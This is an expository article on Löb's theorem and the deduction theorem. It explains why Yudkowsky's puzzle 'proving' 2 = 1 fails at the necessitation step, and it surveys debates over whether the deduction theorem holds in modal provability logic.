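# Löb's theorem, the deduction theorem and agents that reason about their own proofs

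## What do Löb's theorem and the deduction theorem say?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about theories that can describe their own proofs. Martin Löb, a logician at the University of Leeds, published it in 1955. Statements of the form "if C is provable, then C" express confidence in a theory. Löb showed that a theory of arithmetic can prove such a statement only when it already proves C. The deduction theorem is older. Roughly, anyone who derives Y using an extra assumption X has shown, without that assumption, that X implies Y. Mathematicians rely on it whenever they write "suppose that X".

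Both theorems deal with implication and proof, but carelessly applying one to the result of the other gives a "proof" that 2 = 1. Finding the mistake requires care about what it means to assume a statement. Researchers need the same care when they study programs that choose their actions by proving statements about those actions.

### Arithmetic about proofs

A formal theory consists of a language with a fixed set of symbols, axioms in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and A → B. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule.

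The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, the successor of a number (s, meaning "the next number"), addition and multiplication. *Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) gives six axioms that state that zero is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, and that define addition and multiplication step by step. The remaining axioms are instances of induction, one for each formula φ. Each states that if φ holds of 0, and holds of s(x) whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can list them.

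From here on, T stands for any consistent theory (one that proves no contradiction) that includes PA and whose axioms a program can list. The notation T ⊢ A means that T proves A.

PA is officially only about numbers. To express statements about proofs in it, logicians follow Gödel and code formulas as numbers. Church's version gives each symbol a number and uses those numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" gets 1 and "=" gets 3, the formula 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, and factorising 270 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so the same method turns a whole proof into a single enormous number.

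A program can check a proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule. PA can represent any relation that a program can check. So there is a formula Prf(p, a) such that, for particular numbers p and a, PA proves Prf(p, a) when p codes a proof of the formula with code a, and proves its negation when p does not. Putting "there is a p such that" in front and replacing a with the numeral for the code of A gives the sentence □A, which states that there is a proof of A in T. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, warns that the box is slightly misleading, because □A contains only the numeral for A's code, not A itself.

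We need separate names for four things, and we can use 1 + 1 = 2 to distinguish them. In PA's notation, this equation is s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)).

The sentence 1 + 1 = 2 is a string of symbols, with a length and a code. Its truth is a fact about numbers and doesn't depend on anyone having written down axioms. PA ⊢ 1 + 1 = 2 is a claim about PA, made from outside PA in ordinary mathematical prose, and a short derivation establishes it. The axiom x + s(y) = s(x + y) gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0), and the axiom x + 0 = x turns the right-hand side into s(s(0)). The sentence □(1 + 1 = 2) is also a string of symbols in the language of arithmetic, a very long one about the existence of a number with a complicated property.

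□A is a sentence in the language of T, so one can negate it, or put it in front of an arrow, and ask whether T proves the result. This is not possible with T ⊢ A, because the turnstile ⊢ is not a symbol of that language. □A is true exactly when T ⊢ A. But whether □A is true is a separate question from whether T proves □A, and for some theories the answers differ.

### The rules for the box

Almost everything below uses only three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version in 1939, and Löb simplified it.

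- Necessitation: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- Distribution: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Provability of provability: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

Necessitation holds because a proof of A has a code number, and T can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. Distribution holds because a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. Formalizing the argument for necessitation within T gives a proof of □A → □□A. By the textbook's estimate, showing that PA proves this sentence takes about a dozen pages of tedious work.

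Necessitation is a rule about theorems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it applies only to derivations without assumptions, so someone who has merely supposed A may not infer □A. T also does not prove every sentence of the form A → □A. If A is true but T does not prove it, then A → □A is false.

T does prove A → □A, though, when A is a Σ1 ("sigma one") sentence, which states that some search by computer succeeds. "There is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes" is a Σ1 sentence because a program can test the even numbers one by one and stop at the first that qualifies. If a Σ1 sentence is true, the search ends after finitely many steps, and a record of those steps can be turned into a proof of the sentence in T. T can prove this. □A is itself a Σ1 sentence because it states that a search for a proof of A succeeds, so □A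 → □□A is a special case. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb 1955) obtains it this way.

The other tool is the diagonal lemma, which supplies sentences that refer to themselves. For every formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence S that T proves equivalent to the statement that S has property F. In symbols, T ⊢ S ↔ F(⌜S⌝), where ⌜S⌝ is the numeral for the code of S. The construction uses a computable operation that substitutes a formula's own code for its free variable. Let φ(x) be the formula "the result of applying this operation to x has property F". Applying the operation to φ gives the sentence φ(⌜φ⌝), which states that the result of applying the operation to φ has property F. That result is φ(⌜φ⌝) itself, so φ(⌜φ⌝) is the required sentence S.

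Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from these tools in a few lines. Let ⊥ stand for some fixed contradiction, such as 0 ≠ 0, and let Con(T) be the sentence ¬□⊥, which states that T proves no contradiction. The theorem is that a consistent T does not prove Con(T). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, so T ⊢ G → (□G → ⊥). Necessitation and distribution then give T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □⊥). Since T ⊢ □G → □□G, it follows that T ⊢ □G → □⊥. In other words, T proves that if it is consistent, then G is unprovable. Now suppose that T also proved Con(T). It would then prove ¬□G, and therefore G, and therefore (by necessitation) □G. T would then prove both □G and ¬□G, so it would be inconsistent.

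### The deduction theorem

Write T + X for the theory T with the sentence X as one more axiom. The deduction theorem states:

If T + X ⊢ Y, then T ⊢ X → Y.

The converse of the deduction theorem follows from one application of modus ponens, which gets from X and X → Y to Y. Alfred Tarski and Jacques Herbrand found the deduction theorem independently in the 1920s. According to the encyclopedia article *Modern Logic*, Herbrand's work contains the first presentation of the idea, with a proof, for a particular system of logic.

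If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom □⊥, "PA proves a contradiction". The deduction theorem shows why. If PA + □⊥ ⊢ ⊥, then PA ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way to write PA ⊢ ¬□⊥. PA would then prove Con(PA), which Gödel ruled out. PA + □⊥ also proves its own inconsistency, because every proof in PA is also a proof in the larger theory, so a consistent theory can prove that something is provable when it is not.

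The exercise also shows why the box needs a fixed meaning. Throughout, □ means provability in T, even inside a derivation from T + X, and a subscript marks any other theory. PA + Con(PA) trivially proves Con(PA), which is one of its axioms. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA + Con(PA) still cannot prove its own consistency, Con(PA + Con(PA)), which is a different sentence because it also covers the added axiom.

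### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem came out of a question about sentences that assert their own provability. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and a proof of G would lead at once to a contradiction, so G is unprovable. The diagonal lemma also gives a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, T ⊢ H ↔ □H. No such quick argument works for H, because H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither case leads to an immediate contradiction. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked in *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether such a sentence is provable or independent, which means neither provable nor refutable.

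According to *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014), Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He accepted any formula P(x) such that T proves P(n) exactly when n is the code of a theorem of T. By that standard, one can construct one formula that makes the resulting sentence provable and another that makes it refutable. One of these formulas, in a simplified form that Henkin had suggested, amounted to "x is provable or x is q", where q is the code of the resulting sentence. In a review, Henkin objected that this is a different proposition from "x is provable", even though it holds of the same numbers, and that Kreisel had left the case of the standard formula open.

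Löb closed it two years later: the sentence is provable. His first draft dealt with Henkin's question alone, and a referee suggested the more general statement that now bears Löb's name. Visser later asked Henkin whether he had been that referee, and Henkin said yes. The general statement is this:

If T ⊢ □C → C, then T ⊢ C.

Henkin's question then takes one step to answer. Since T ⊢ H ↔ □H includes T ⊢ □H → H, Löb's theorem gives T ⊢ H. The proof of the theorem applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then C".

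Logicians call □C → C a reflection statement. Anyone who believes that PA proves only truths will accept every reflection statement for PA. Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* asks which of them the theory itself can prove. If T proves C, then it trivially proves □C → C too. For example, PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, so it proves "if X, then 1 + 1 = 2" for any X, including "1 + 1 = 2 is provable". Löb's theorem adds that T proves □C → C only if it proves C.

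At the opposite extreme, let C be ⊥. The reflection statement □⊥ → ⊥ is Con(T). If T proved it, Löb's theorem would give T ⊢ ⊥, and T would be inconsistent, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's. For example, PA proves that 1 + 1 is not 3, but it does not prove "if 1 + 1 = 3 is provable, then 1 + 1 = 3". If it proved both, it would also prove "1 + 1 = 3 is not provable". Since a theory that fails to prove even one sentence is consistent, PA would then prove its own consistency. Church calls such theories "maximally modest", which is fair as long as one remembers that Löb's theorem forces this modesty on them.

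The theorem has a second form, a sentence that T itself proves:

T ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

Löb's rule is a fact about T: if T ⊢ □C → C, then T ⊢ C. Löb's axiom, □(□C → C) → □C, expresses this fact in the language of T, so it can be used in further derivations within T. To derive the rule from the axiom, suppose T ⊢ □C → C. Necessitation gives T ⊢ □(□C → C), the axiom gives T ⊢ □C, and modus ponens with the original implication gives T ⊢ C. Halbach and Visser also derive the axiom from the rule, so the two forms are equally strong given the derivability conditions.

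Adding Löb's axiom to distribution, necessitation and ordinary propositional logic gives a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that the theorems of GL are exactly the general laws of □ that PA can prove. A program can therefore answer any question about provability that can be written with boxes and arrows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Smiley was the first person to write Löb's axiom as a principle of modal logic, in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics that did not consider arithmetic.

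Löb's theorem itself is not in serious doubt. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, proved it in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every inference by machine. His proof is for a theory of hereditarily finite sets (finite sets whose members, members' members and so on are all finite) rather than for PA, and builds on Lawrence Paulson's earlier formalisation of Gödel's theorems. It uses the deduction theorem to show that implications chain together, by moving a condition into the assumptions and then back out. The two theorems can therefore be used together without absurdity.

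### Agents that act on proofs

An agent that acts on proofs is a program that searches for proofs in T about its own actions and uses them to choose what to do. It might have a list of possible outputs and go through proofs in order of length, looking for theorems such as "if this program outputs a, the payoff is 10". When the search ends, it outputs the action with the highest proven payoff. Sentences about the program can be written in arithmetic, as sentences about proofs can, because a program can be coded as a number and running it is a computation. The diagonal construction lets the program's text refer to itself.

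Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the safety of advanced AI. In a passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces, he says the 1955 theorem appears repeatedly in the institute's papers because it illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm "considers its own output as part of the universe".

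Imagine a simple agent, a program that searches through all the proofs of T for a proof that it will press a certain button. If it finds one, it presses the button. Otherwise it searches forever. Let H be the sentence "this program presses the button". T can prove from the program's text that H holds exactly when H is provable in T, so H is one of Henkin's sentences. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ H, so the search succeeds and the program presses the button.

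## What is wrong with the argument that uses both theorems to prove 2 = 1?

The "proof" that 2 = 1 comes from a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, set for readers at the end of his blog post *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The post introduces a cartoon proof of Löb's theorem that he and Marcello Herreshoff had drawn.

The puzzle starts from two statements in English. Löb's theorem shows that whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C. The deduction theorem shows that whenever assuming H enables us to prove F, the implication H → F is a theorem. Applying the deduction theorem to Löb's theorem gives, for every sentence C,

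(□C → C) → C.

By ordinary propositional logic, (P → Q) → Q implies ¬P → Q. With □C for P and C for Q, the result is

¬□C → C,

or, in the post's words, "all statements which lack proofs are true". There is no proof that 2 = 1. Therefore 2 = 1. Yudkowsky asked his readers to pinpoint the flaw exactly.

The propositional step is valid, though it puzzled some readers. An implication in classical logic is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So if P is false, P → Q is true, and Q then follows from (P → Q) → Q. One reader took P as smoke and Q as fire, and could not see why the absence of smoke should imply fire. The conclusion is strange because the premise, "if smoke implies fire, then there is fire", is strange. The premise is false only when there is neither smoke nor fire, so it means "there is smoke or there is fire". In general, (P → Q) → Q is equivalent to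 P ∨ Q, "P or Q".

### The argument fails before it reaches 2 = 1

The formula (□C → C) → C is therefore equivalent to □C ∨ C, which means that either T proves C or C is true. The next line of the puzzle, ¬□C → C, is equivalent to both.

Let T be PA and let C be ⊥. Since ⊥ is false, □⊥ ∨ ⊥ reduces to □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. Choosing 2 = 1 for C makes no difference, because PA refutes 2 = 1, so a proof of 2 = 1 would give a proof of a contradiction. The puzzle's argument therefore reaches the conclusion that PA is inconsistent two lines before the statement that 2 = 1 has no proof.

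This is why a very common answer to the puzzle misses the error. According to that answer, the argument can't use its last premise, ¬□(2 = 1), because nobody can prove it. A proof within PA would establish PA's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Gödel's theorem does rule out such a proof, but the puzzle only needs ¬□(2 = 1) to be true, and anyone who believes that PA is consistent believes that it is true. Larry D'Anna, a commenter who worked through the puzzle in detail, replied that the answer also doesn't block the conclusion. If PA proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1, assuming that PA proves only truths. If it doesn't, then 2 = 1 by the puzzle's formula. Neither case requires a proof that 2 = 1 is unprovable.

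Brian Jaress, another commenter, tried a more careful version. He kept PA ⊢ ¬□C → C and concluded only that if PA proves a sentence to be unprovable, then PA proves that sentence. This is true, and a short proof avoids the puzzle's formula. If PA ⊢ ¬□C, then PA ⊢ □C → C, because an implication follows from the negation of its condition. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ C. D'Anna objected only to Jaress's derivation, which still used the deduction theorem where it does not apply.

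PA does prove the formula □C ∨ C for some sentences C. It does so whenever it proves C, and also when C is Gödel's sentence G, which PA does not prove. Since PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, the formula □G ∨ G is equivalent in PA to □G ∨ ¬□G, an instance of "A or not A". The mistake is to think Löb's theorem implies that PA proves the formula for every C.

### What the deduction theorem needs

Let X be the sentence □C → C. By the deduction theorem, if T + X ⊢ C, then T ⊢ X → C. D'Anna's first diagnosis was that nobody had supplied the derivation of C in T + X. By Löb's theorem, if T ⊢ X, then T ⊢ C. Both the premise and the conclusion of Löb's theorem are about derivations in T, not in the larger theory T + X.

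These claims are very different when T does not prove X. For C = ⊥, Löb's theorem states that if T proves its own consistency, then T proves a contradiction. It does not show how to derive a contradiction from the assumption that T is consistent, and such a derivation would be alarming.

The puzzle's English wording hides the difference because "whenever we have □C → C" can mean either "whenever □C → C is true" or "whenever □C → C is a theorem". Löb's theorem needs the second reading, while the deduction theorem would let us assume that X is true. One commenter had never seen a text in which "we have" referred to provability. Another replied that he had never used one in which it did not, and that the distinction usually doesn't matter, which may be why readers overlook it. Rice, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, finds that the illegitimate move becomes obvious once both theorems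 are written in symbols.

The deduction theorem holds for PA, as it does for other theories in ordinary first-order logic. The argument fails because there is no derivation to apply the theorem to.

### The proof of Löb's theorem in ten steps

D'Anna's answer did not satisfy Yudkowsky, who wanted readers to name one of the ten steps in the cartoon's proof. He asked why those ten steps, starting from T + X instead of T, do not show that T + X ⊢ C. If they did, the missing derivation would exist and the argument that 2 = 1 would succeed.

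The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) compares L with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If that sentence were true, Santa Claus would exist. But this is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. L is not paradoxical in this way, because it concerns provability in T instead of truth. The proof of Löb's theorem therefore needs more than the Santa Claus argument.

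The diagonal lemma gives T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → C). Applying necessitation and distribution to each direction gives the first line of the table. The other lines follow D'Anna's translation of the cartoon into symbols.

| Step | What T proves | Reason | Depends on the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | construction of L | no |
| 2 | □C → C | hypothesis of Löb's theorem | yes |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | distribution | no |
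| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | steps 1 and 3 | no |
| 5 | □L → □□L | provability of provability | no |
| 6 | □L → □C | steps 4 and 5 | no |
| 7 | □L → C | steps 6 and 2 | yes |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | necessitation applied to step 7 | yes |
| 9 | □L | steps 8 and 1 | yes |
| 10 | C | steps 9 and 7, by modus ponens | yes |

(The cartoon cites only step 1 as the reason for step 9, a slip that a reader caught.)

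Without the hypothesis, the proof in T gets only as far as step 6: if L is provable, then C is provable. The hypothesis that C is true if it is provable then gives step 7, that C is true if L is provable. T has now proved the implication that L states. Step 8 states, within T, that this implication has a proof. By step 1, L then has a proof too, so C follows from step 7.

### Why step 8 fails under an assumption

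We can run the same steps in T + X. Step 2 is available because X is an axiom. T proves steps 1, 3 and 5 without any hypothesis, so T + X proves them too. Steps 4, 6 and 7 follow by propositional logic. The argument is valid up to this point, and T + X ⊢ □L → C.

Step 8 would be T + X ⊢ □(□L → C). Necessitation takes us from T ⊢ A to T ⊢ □A, but we have proved □L → C only in T + X. The box still refers to T, so step 8 would mean that T alone proves □L → C, even though our proof used the extra axiom X. Nothing justifies this step, so the derivation stops at step 7.

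Douglas Knight was the first commenter to give this answer, and Yudkowsky congratulated him and deleted the answer from Knight's comment. D'Anna found it by writing out the ten lines from the assumption, and he objected that no rule of first-order logic allows the eighth. He later described the proof as nine steps inside PA and one that uses a fact about PA, namely necessitation.

Step 5 also adds a box, yet it survives. The difference is that □L → □□L is an implication that T proves, so every larger theory can use it. To rescue step 8 in the same way, T would have to prove

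(□L → C) → □(□L → C).

T proves A → □A when A is a Σ1 sentence, but □L → C is not generally Σ1. When C is ⊥, for example, it means that a search for a proof of L never succeeds.

The same problem came up in the discussion of Andrew Critch's post *Löb's Lemma*, which uses the deduction theorem in proving Löb's theorem. A commenter asked how this could be legitimate, since if one could assume A, infer □A by necessitation and then apply the deduction theorem, every sentence A → □A would be a theorem. Critch agreed that the two rules cannot be combined without restriction and added a warning to the post. He explained that if PA + X proves Y, then PA can prove that PA + X proves Y, but it does not follow that PA + X can prove that PA proves Y.

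Rice notes that adding X to T enlarges the set of sentences A that the theory proves, and may also enlarge the set of sentences A for which it proves □A. Necessitation requires the second set to contain the first. This holds for T but can fail for T + X, even when A is X itself. For example, suppose that X is Con(T) and that T + Con(T) is consistent. Then T + Con(T) proves Con(T) but not □Con(T). Löb's axiom with C = ⊥ gives T ⊢ □Con(T) → □⊥, so if T + Con(T) proved □Con(T), it would also prove □⊥, which contradicts Con(T).

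Setting C = ⊥ in the table also shows that the argument goes from a true statement to a false one at step 8. Let T be PA. Then L is equivalent to ¬□L, so it is Gödel's sentence, and the assumption X is Con(PA). Step 7 becomes ¬□L, which is true because PA does not prove L. Step 8 becomes □¬□L, which means that PA proves that it does not prove L. This is false, because PA would then also prove L, which is equivalent to ¬□L in PA, and it does not. Step 9 is the false claim that PA proves L, and step 10 combines it with step 7 to get ⊥.

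### Why the two diagnoses agree

D'Anna argued that the deduction theorem requires T + X ⊢ C and that Löb's theorem does not provide it. Yudkowsky asked why the proof of Löb's theorem does not provide it either. The answer is step 8, and D'Anna said that both views were correct.

Some commenters found Yudkowsky's demand strange. One asked whether we don't prove theorems so that we can use them without looking inside the proofs again. Jaress thought the puzzle misused two theorems, and that it was odd to locate the flaw in a line of someone else's valid proof. They had a point, because D'Anna's first answer is enough to reject the puzzle's inference. But that answer leaves open whether someone could supply the missing derivation. The proof of Löb's theorem looks very much like a derivation of C from □C → C, so it helps to know why it isn't one.

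Looking inside also reveals what is missing. We have T + X ⊢ □L → C, so the deduction theorem, properly used, gives T ⊢ X → (□L → C). Necessitation and distribution then give

T ⊢ □X → □(□L → C).

We can therefore reach step 8 if we have □X. Assuming that X is a theorem gives us □X, but assuming only that X is true does not. From □X, the remaining steps lead to □C. This implication, □(□C → C) → □C, is Löb's axiom.

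Löb's theorem, written as the single formula □(□C → C) → □C, needs both outer boxes. One commenter proposed (□C → C) → □C instead. But (P → Q) → P is true exactly when P is, so this formula is equivalent to □C. When C = ⊥, it means that T is inconsistent, as does the original formula, (□C → C) → C.

### Could another derivation succeed?

The failure of step 8 shows that one derivation of C from X does not work, but another might. To rule this out, we need a reason why T + X cannot prove C, at least for some C.

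If we grant that PA proves only truths, then every reflection statement □C → C is true, as an article in *Inference* points out. Adding one to PA therefore gives a theory with only true axioms, which cannot prove a false sentence. In particular, PA + (□(2 = 1) → 2 = 1) does not prove 2 = 1.

The same point holds when C = ⊥, in which case X is Con(PA). The derivation that the puzzle needs would show that PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent. By the deduction theorem, PA would then prove Con(PA) → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. Two exercises in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain why PA does not prove □⊥. PA proves only truths, so whenever it proves □A, there is a proof of A. If PA proved □⊥, there would be a proof of ⊥ and PA would be inconsistent.

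Assuming that T is consistent would not be enough here. The theory PA + □⊥, for example, is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. If T is this theory and the box now refers to provability in T, then T refutes Con(T), so T + Con(T) proves everything. For C = ⊥, the puzzle's formula is then a theorem of T. Rice was unsure whether the formula leads to an actual contradiction, and in this theory it does not. T proves a false sentence about its own proofs, but because T is consistent, it does not prove 2 = 1.

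### Changing what the box refers to

Step 8 fails because the box refers to T while the proof takes place in T + X, so one might let the box refer to T + X instead. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had meant this, and whether L should change too. D'Anna replied that the box still meant provability in PA, but the alternative is worth trying.

If U is the larger theory and □ᵤ means provability in U, we can choose a new L such that U ⊢ □ᵤL ↔ □ᵤ(□ᵤL → C). The derivability conditions hold for □ᵤ because U includes PA and a program can list U's axioms. Step 8 now works, because whenever U proves a sentence, U also proves that the sentence is a theorem of U.

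Step 2 now fails instead. The new proof needs U ⊢ □ᵤC → C, but the axiom we added to T was □C → C, where □ means provability in T. Since U can prove everything that T can, and possibly more, "if U proves C, then C" is at least as strong as "if T proves C, then C", and the axiom does not supply it. By Löb's theorem for U, U proves □ᵤC → C only if it already proves C, which is what we were trying to show. When T is PA and C is ⊥, step 2 would require PA + Con(PA) to prove Con(PA + Con(PA)), which Gödel's second theorem forbids. Reading the box as provability in T makes step 2 available but step 8 invalid, so neither reading allows both steps.

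We can get both steps by changing the axiom as well. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Z that T proves equivalent to "if T + Z proves C, then C". Let V be T + Z. Then V proves the reflection statement for its own provability, □ᵥC → C, so all ten steps succeed and V ⊢ C. The deduction theorem then correctly gives T ⊢ Z → C.

If C is 2 = 1, then V proves 2 = 1 and is inconsistent. But Z is false, since V proves 2 = 1 and 2 is not 1, so T is not inconsistent. The rest of the puzzle's argument needs the premise that V does not prove 2 = 1, and this time that premise is false.

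## When may an assumption be turned into the condition of an implication?

The deduction theorem lets us convert a proof of Y in T + X into a proof of X → Y in T. We prove the theorem by doing this conversion line by line, so we can see which rules of inference can make it fail when applied to an assumption.

### The proof for first-order theories

A first-order theory such as PA has logical axioms and axioms of its own. Its rules of inference are modus ponens and generalisation. Generalisation derives ∀x A ("A holds for every x") from A. Mathematicians use it when they prove something about an arbitrary number x and conclude that it holds for all numbers.

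Suppose T + X ⊢ Y. Then there is a finite list of formulas B₁, …, Bₙ that ends in Y, where each formula is an axiom, is X, or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. We show by induction on i that T ⊢ X → Bᵢ, assuming at each step that this holds for all earlier formulas.

| Why Bᵢ is in the list | Why T proves X → Bᵢ |
|---|---|
| Bᵢ is an axiom | T proves Bᵢ, and Bᵢ → (X → Bᵢ) is a tautology |
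| Bᵢ is X | X → X is a tautology |
| Bᵢ follows from Bⱼ and Bⱼ → Bᵢ by modus ponens | T proves X → Bⱼ and X → (Bⱼ → Bᵢ), which together imply X → Bᵢ |
| Bᵢ is ∀x Bⱼ and follows from Bⱼ by generalisation | T proves X → Bⱼ, and therefore ∀x(X → Bⱼ); if x is not free in X, a logical axiom then gives X → ∀x Bⱼ |

The last line of the list gives T ⊢ X → Y. The new proof has at most three times as many lines as the old one. According to *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?* (Hakli and Negri, 2010), Herbrand also argued by induction on the proof, and Paul Bernays gave the theorem its name in 1934.

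The last row of the table comes with a condition. A variable is free in a formula if no "for every" or "there is" governs it, so x is free in x = 0 but not in ∀x(x = 0). To see why the condition matters, assume x = 0 and generalise to ∀x(x = 0). If we could now discharge the assumption (turn it into the condition of an implication), we would get

x = 0 → ∀x(x = 0).

The formula x = 0 → ∀x(x = 0) means that if x is zero, then every number is zero. If we generalise it over x and then substitute 0 for x, we get 0 = 0 → ∀x(x = 0). Since 0 = 0, every number would be zero.

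Some textbooks prevent this by forbidding generalisation over a variable that is free in an assumption. Elliott Mendelson's textbook leaves generalisation unrestricted and restricts the deduction theorem instead, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Does FS Violate the Deduction Theorem?*, a post on the logic blog M-Phi. The two conventions give the assumption x = 0 different meanings. With restricted generalisation, it means that some particular number, called x, is zero, whereas with unrestricted generalisation it amounts to "every x is zero", so ∀x(x = 0) follows.

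The problem cannot arise when X is a sentence, because a sentence has no free variables. In the puzzle about 2 = 1, X was the sentence □C → C, so the deduction theorem held without restriction.

### The same trouble with the box

Necessitation is a fact about PA, not one of its rules. In GL it is a rule, alongside modus ponens. The same is true in K, the weakest "normal" modal logic, which is GL without Löb's axiom. In other modal logics, □A can mean that A is necessary or that somebody knows A.

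If we assume A, infer □A by necessitation, and then discharge A, we get A → □A. Hakli and Negri quote an example from the logician Melvin Fitting: if it is raining, then it is necessarily raining. If □ means provability in T, the formula means that T proves every truth.

We can use a possible-worlds model to show that A → □A is not a theorem of GL. Such a model has a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and a truth value for every letter at every world. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at all the worlds accessible from it. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2022) gives a machine-checked proof that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas true at every world of every finite model in which no world is accessible from itself and the relation is transitive (if v is accessible from u and u from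 w, then v is accessible from w).

GL does not prove A → □A. A counterexample is a model with two worlds, w and u, where u is accessible from w and there are no other connections. If A is true at w and false at u, then □A is false at w, so A → □A is false there too. K does not prove A → □A either, since GL proves everything that K proves.

### Does the deduction theorem fail in modal logic?

Nobody in this dispute thinks that A → □A is a law. The disagreement is about whether the deduction theorem fails for modal logic, and Hakli and Negri found opposite answers in the literature. Suman Ganguli and Anil Nerode wrote in 2004 that "in its usual form the Deduction Theorem fails for modal logic". Brian Chellas's standard textbook of 1980 states the theorem for modal systems and leaves the "rather easy" proof as an exercise.

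Ronald Fagin and three co-authors explain how the deduction theorem can fail in a 1995 book on reasoning about knowledge. They count B as provable from A if there is a list of formulas ending in B in which each formula is an axiom, is A itself, or follows from earlier formulas by one of the system's rules. By this definition, □A is provable from A in one step, using the rule that infers □A from A. But A → □A is not a theorem, so the deduction theorem fails.

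Craig Smoryński's 1984 definition allows the same step. He kept the deduction theorem for derivations that do not use necessitation. He also suggested dropping necessitation and adding □A as an axiom for every axiom A.

Hakli and Negri accept the reasoning of Fagin and his co-authors but reject their definition. Logicians designed axiomatic systems for proving theorems. Every line of an ordinary proof is a theorem, so necessitation is always safe there. Anyone who adds assumptions to such a system has to decide whether the old rules apply to them. Hakli and Negri allow necessitation only for formulas derived without assumptions.

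With this restriction, the proof of the deduction theorem needs one new case. If a line □B comes from B by necessitation, B has a derivation without assumptions. So □B is a theorem, and X → □B follows from it by propositional logic. Hakli and Negri also prove that □A cannot be derived from A under their rule when A is a single letter, which removes the standard counterexample.

The restriction resembles the one on generalisation, a comparison J. Jay Zeman had pursued decades earlier. Zeman (1967), in *The Deduction Theorem in S4, S4.2, and S5*, remarked that the theorem is easy to state and that the difficulty lies in defining a "proof from hypotheses". His definition is more permissive than Hakli and Negri's. In S4, which is K with the axioms □A → A and □A → □□A added, he permits necessitation under assumptions as long as each assumption is "completely modalized", as formulas that begin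 with a box are.

We may keep □A as an assumption while we apply necessitation, but not A itself. Suppose we have derived B from □A. Then □A → B is a theorem, so □□A → □B is a theorem too. Combining this with □A → □□A gives □A → □B. Every step is available in GL, so the argument also works for provability.

Hakli and Negri's convention seems better for ordinary reasoning, because "suppose that A" normally means "suppose that A is true", and we want conclusions that are true if A is. The other definition is useful in cases like Fitting's example, in which a logician wants to know what happens to K when every formula □X → X is added as a premise. These premises are meant as logical truths, so necessitation should apply to them.

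*Provability Models* (Mojtahedi and Sierra Miranda, 2025) also uses the unrestricted definition of derivability, under which all the rules of a theory apply to the premises. One of the rules it discusses is Löb's rule, which infers C from □C → C. In a theory with this rule, C is derivable from □C → C in one step, so the derivation missing from the puzzle exists in a respectable sense of "derivable". But the deduction theorem fails for that sense, because GL does not prove (□C → C) → C. If C is false at both worlds of the two-world model, then □C is false at w, so □C → C is true there and (□C → C) → C is false.

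### Admissible and derivable rules

Hakli and Negri discuss another argument that the deduction theorem fails, which David Basin and two co-authors gave in 1998 using possible worlds. Basin and his co-authors take the deduction theorem to imply that if B is true at every world whenever A is true at every world, then A → B is true at every world. When B is □A, the condition holds, but A → □A can be false at some worlds.

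Hakli and Negri reply that this reading makes the deduction theorem stronger than it is. The deduction theorem applies when B can be derived from A. The condition here guarantees only that if A is a theorem, then B is a theorem, which can be true even when B cannot be derived from A. Zeman gave a simple example in 1973, in a criticism of Robert Feys. Let P and Q be two different propositional letters. P is not a theorem, so it is trivially true that if P is a theorem, then Q is. But Q does not follow from P, and P → Q is not a tautology.

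Logicians call a rule *derivable* in a system if the system's other rules lead from its premises to its conclusion, and *admissible* if its conclusion is a theorem whenever its premises are. Every derivable rule is admissible, but the converse is false. Hakli and Negri's example is the cut rule in Gerhard Gentzen's sequent calculus, a system for deriving statements of the form "these assumptions yield that conclusion". Roughly, cut lets us conclude B once we have proved a lemma and proved B from that lemma. Gentzen showed that anything provable with cut is also provable without it, so cut is admissible. But it is not derivable, because the other rules do not in general lead from its two premises to its conclusion.

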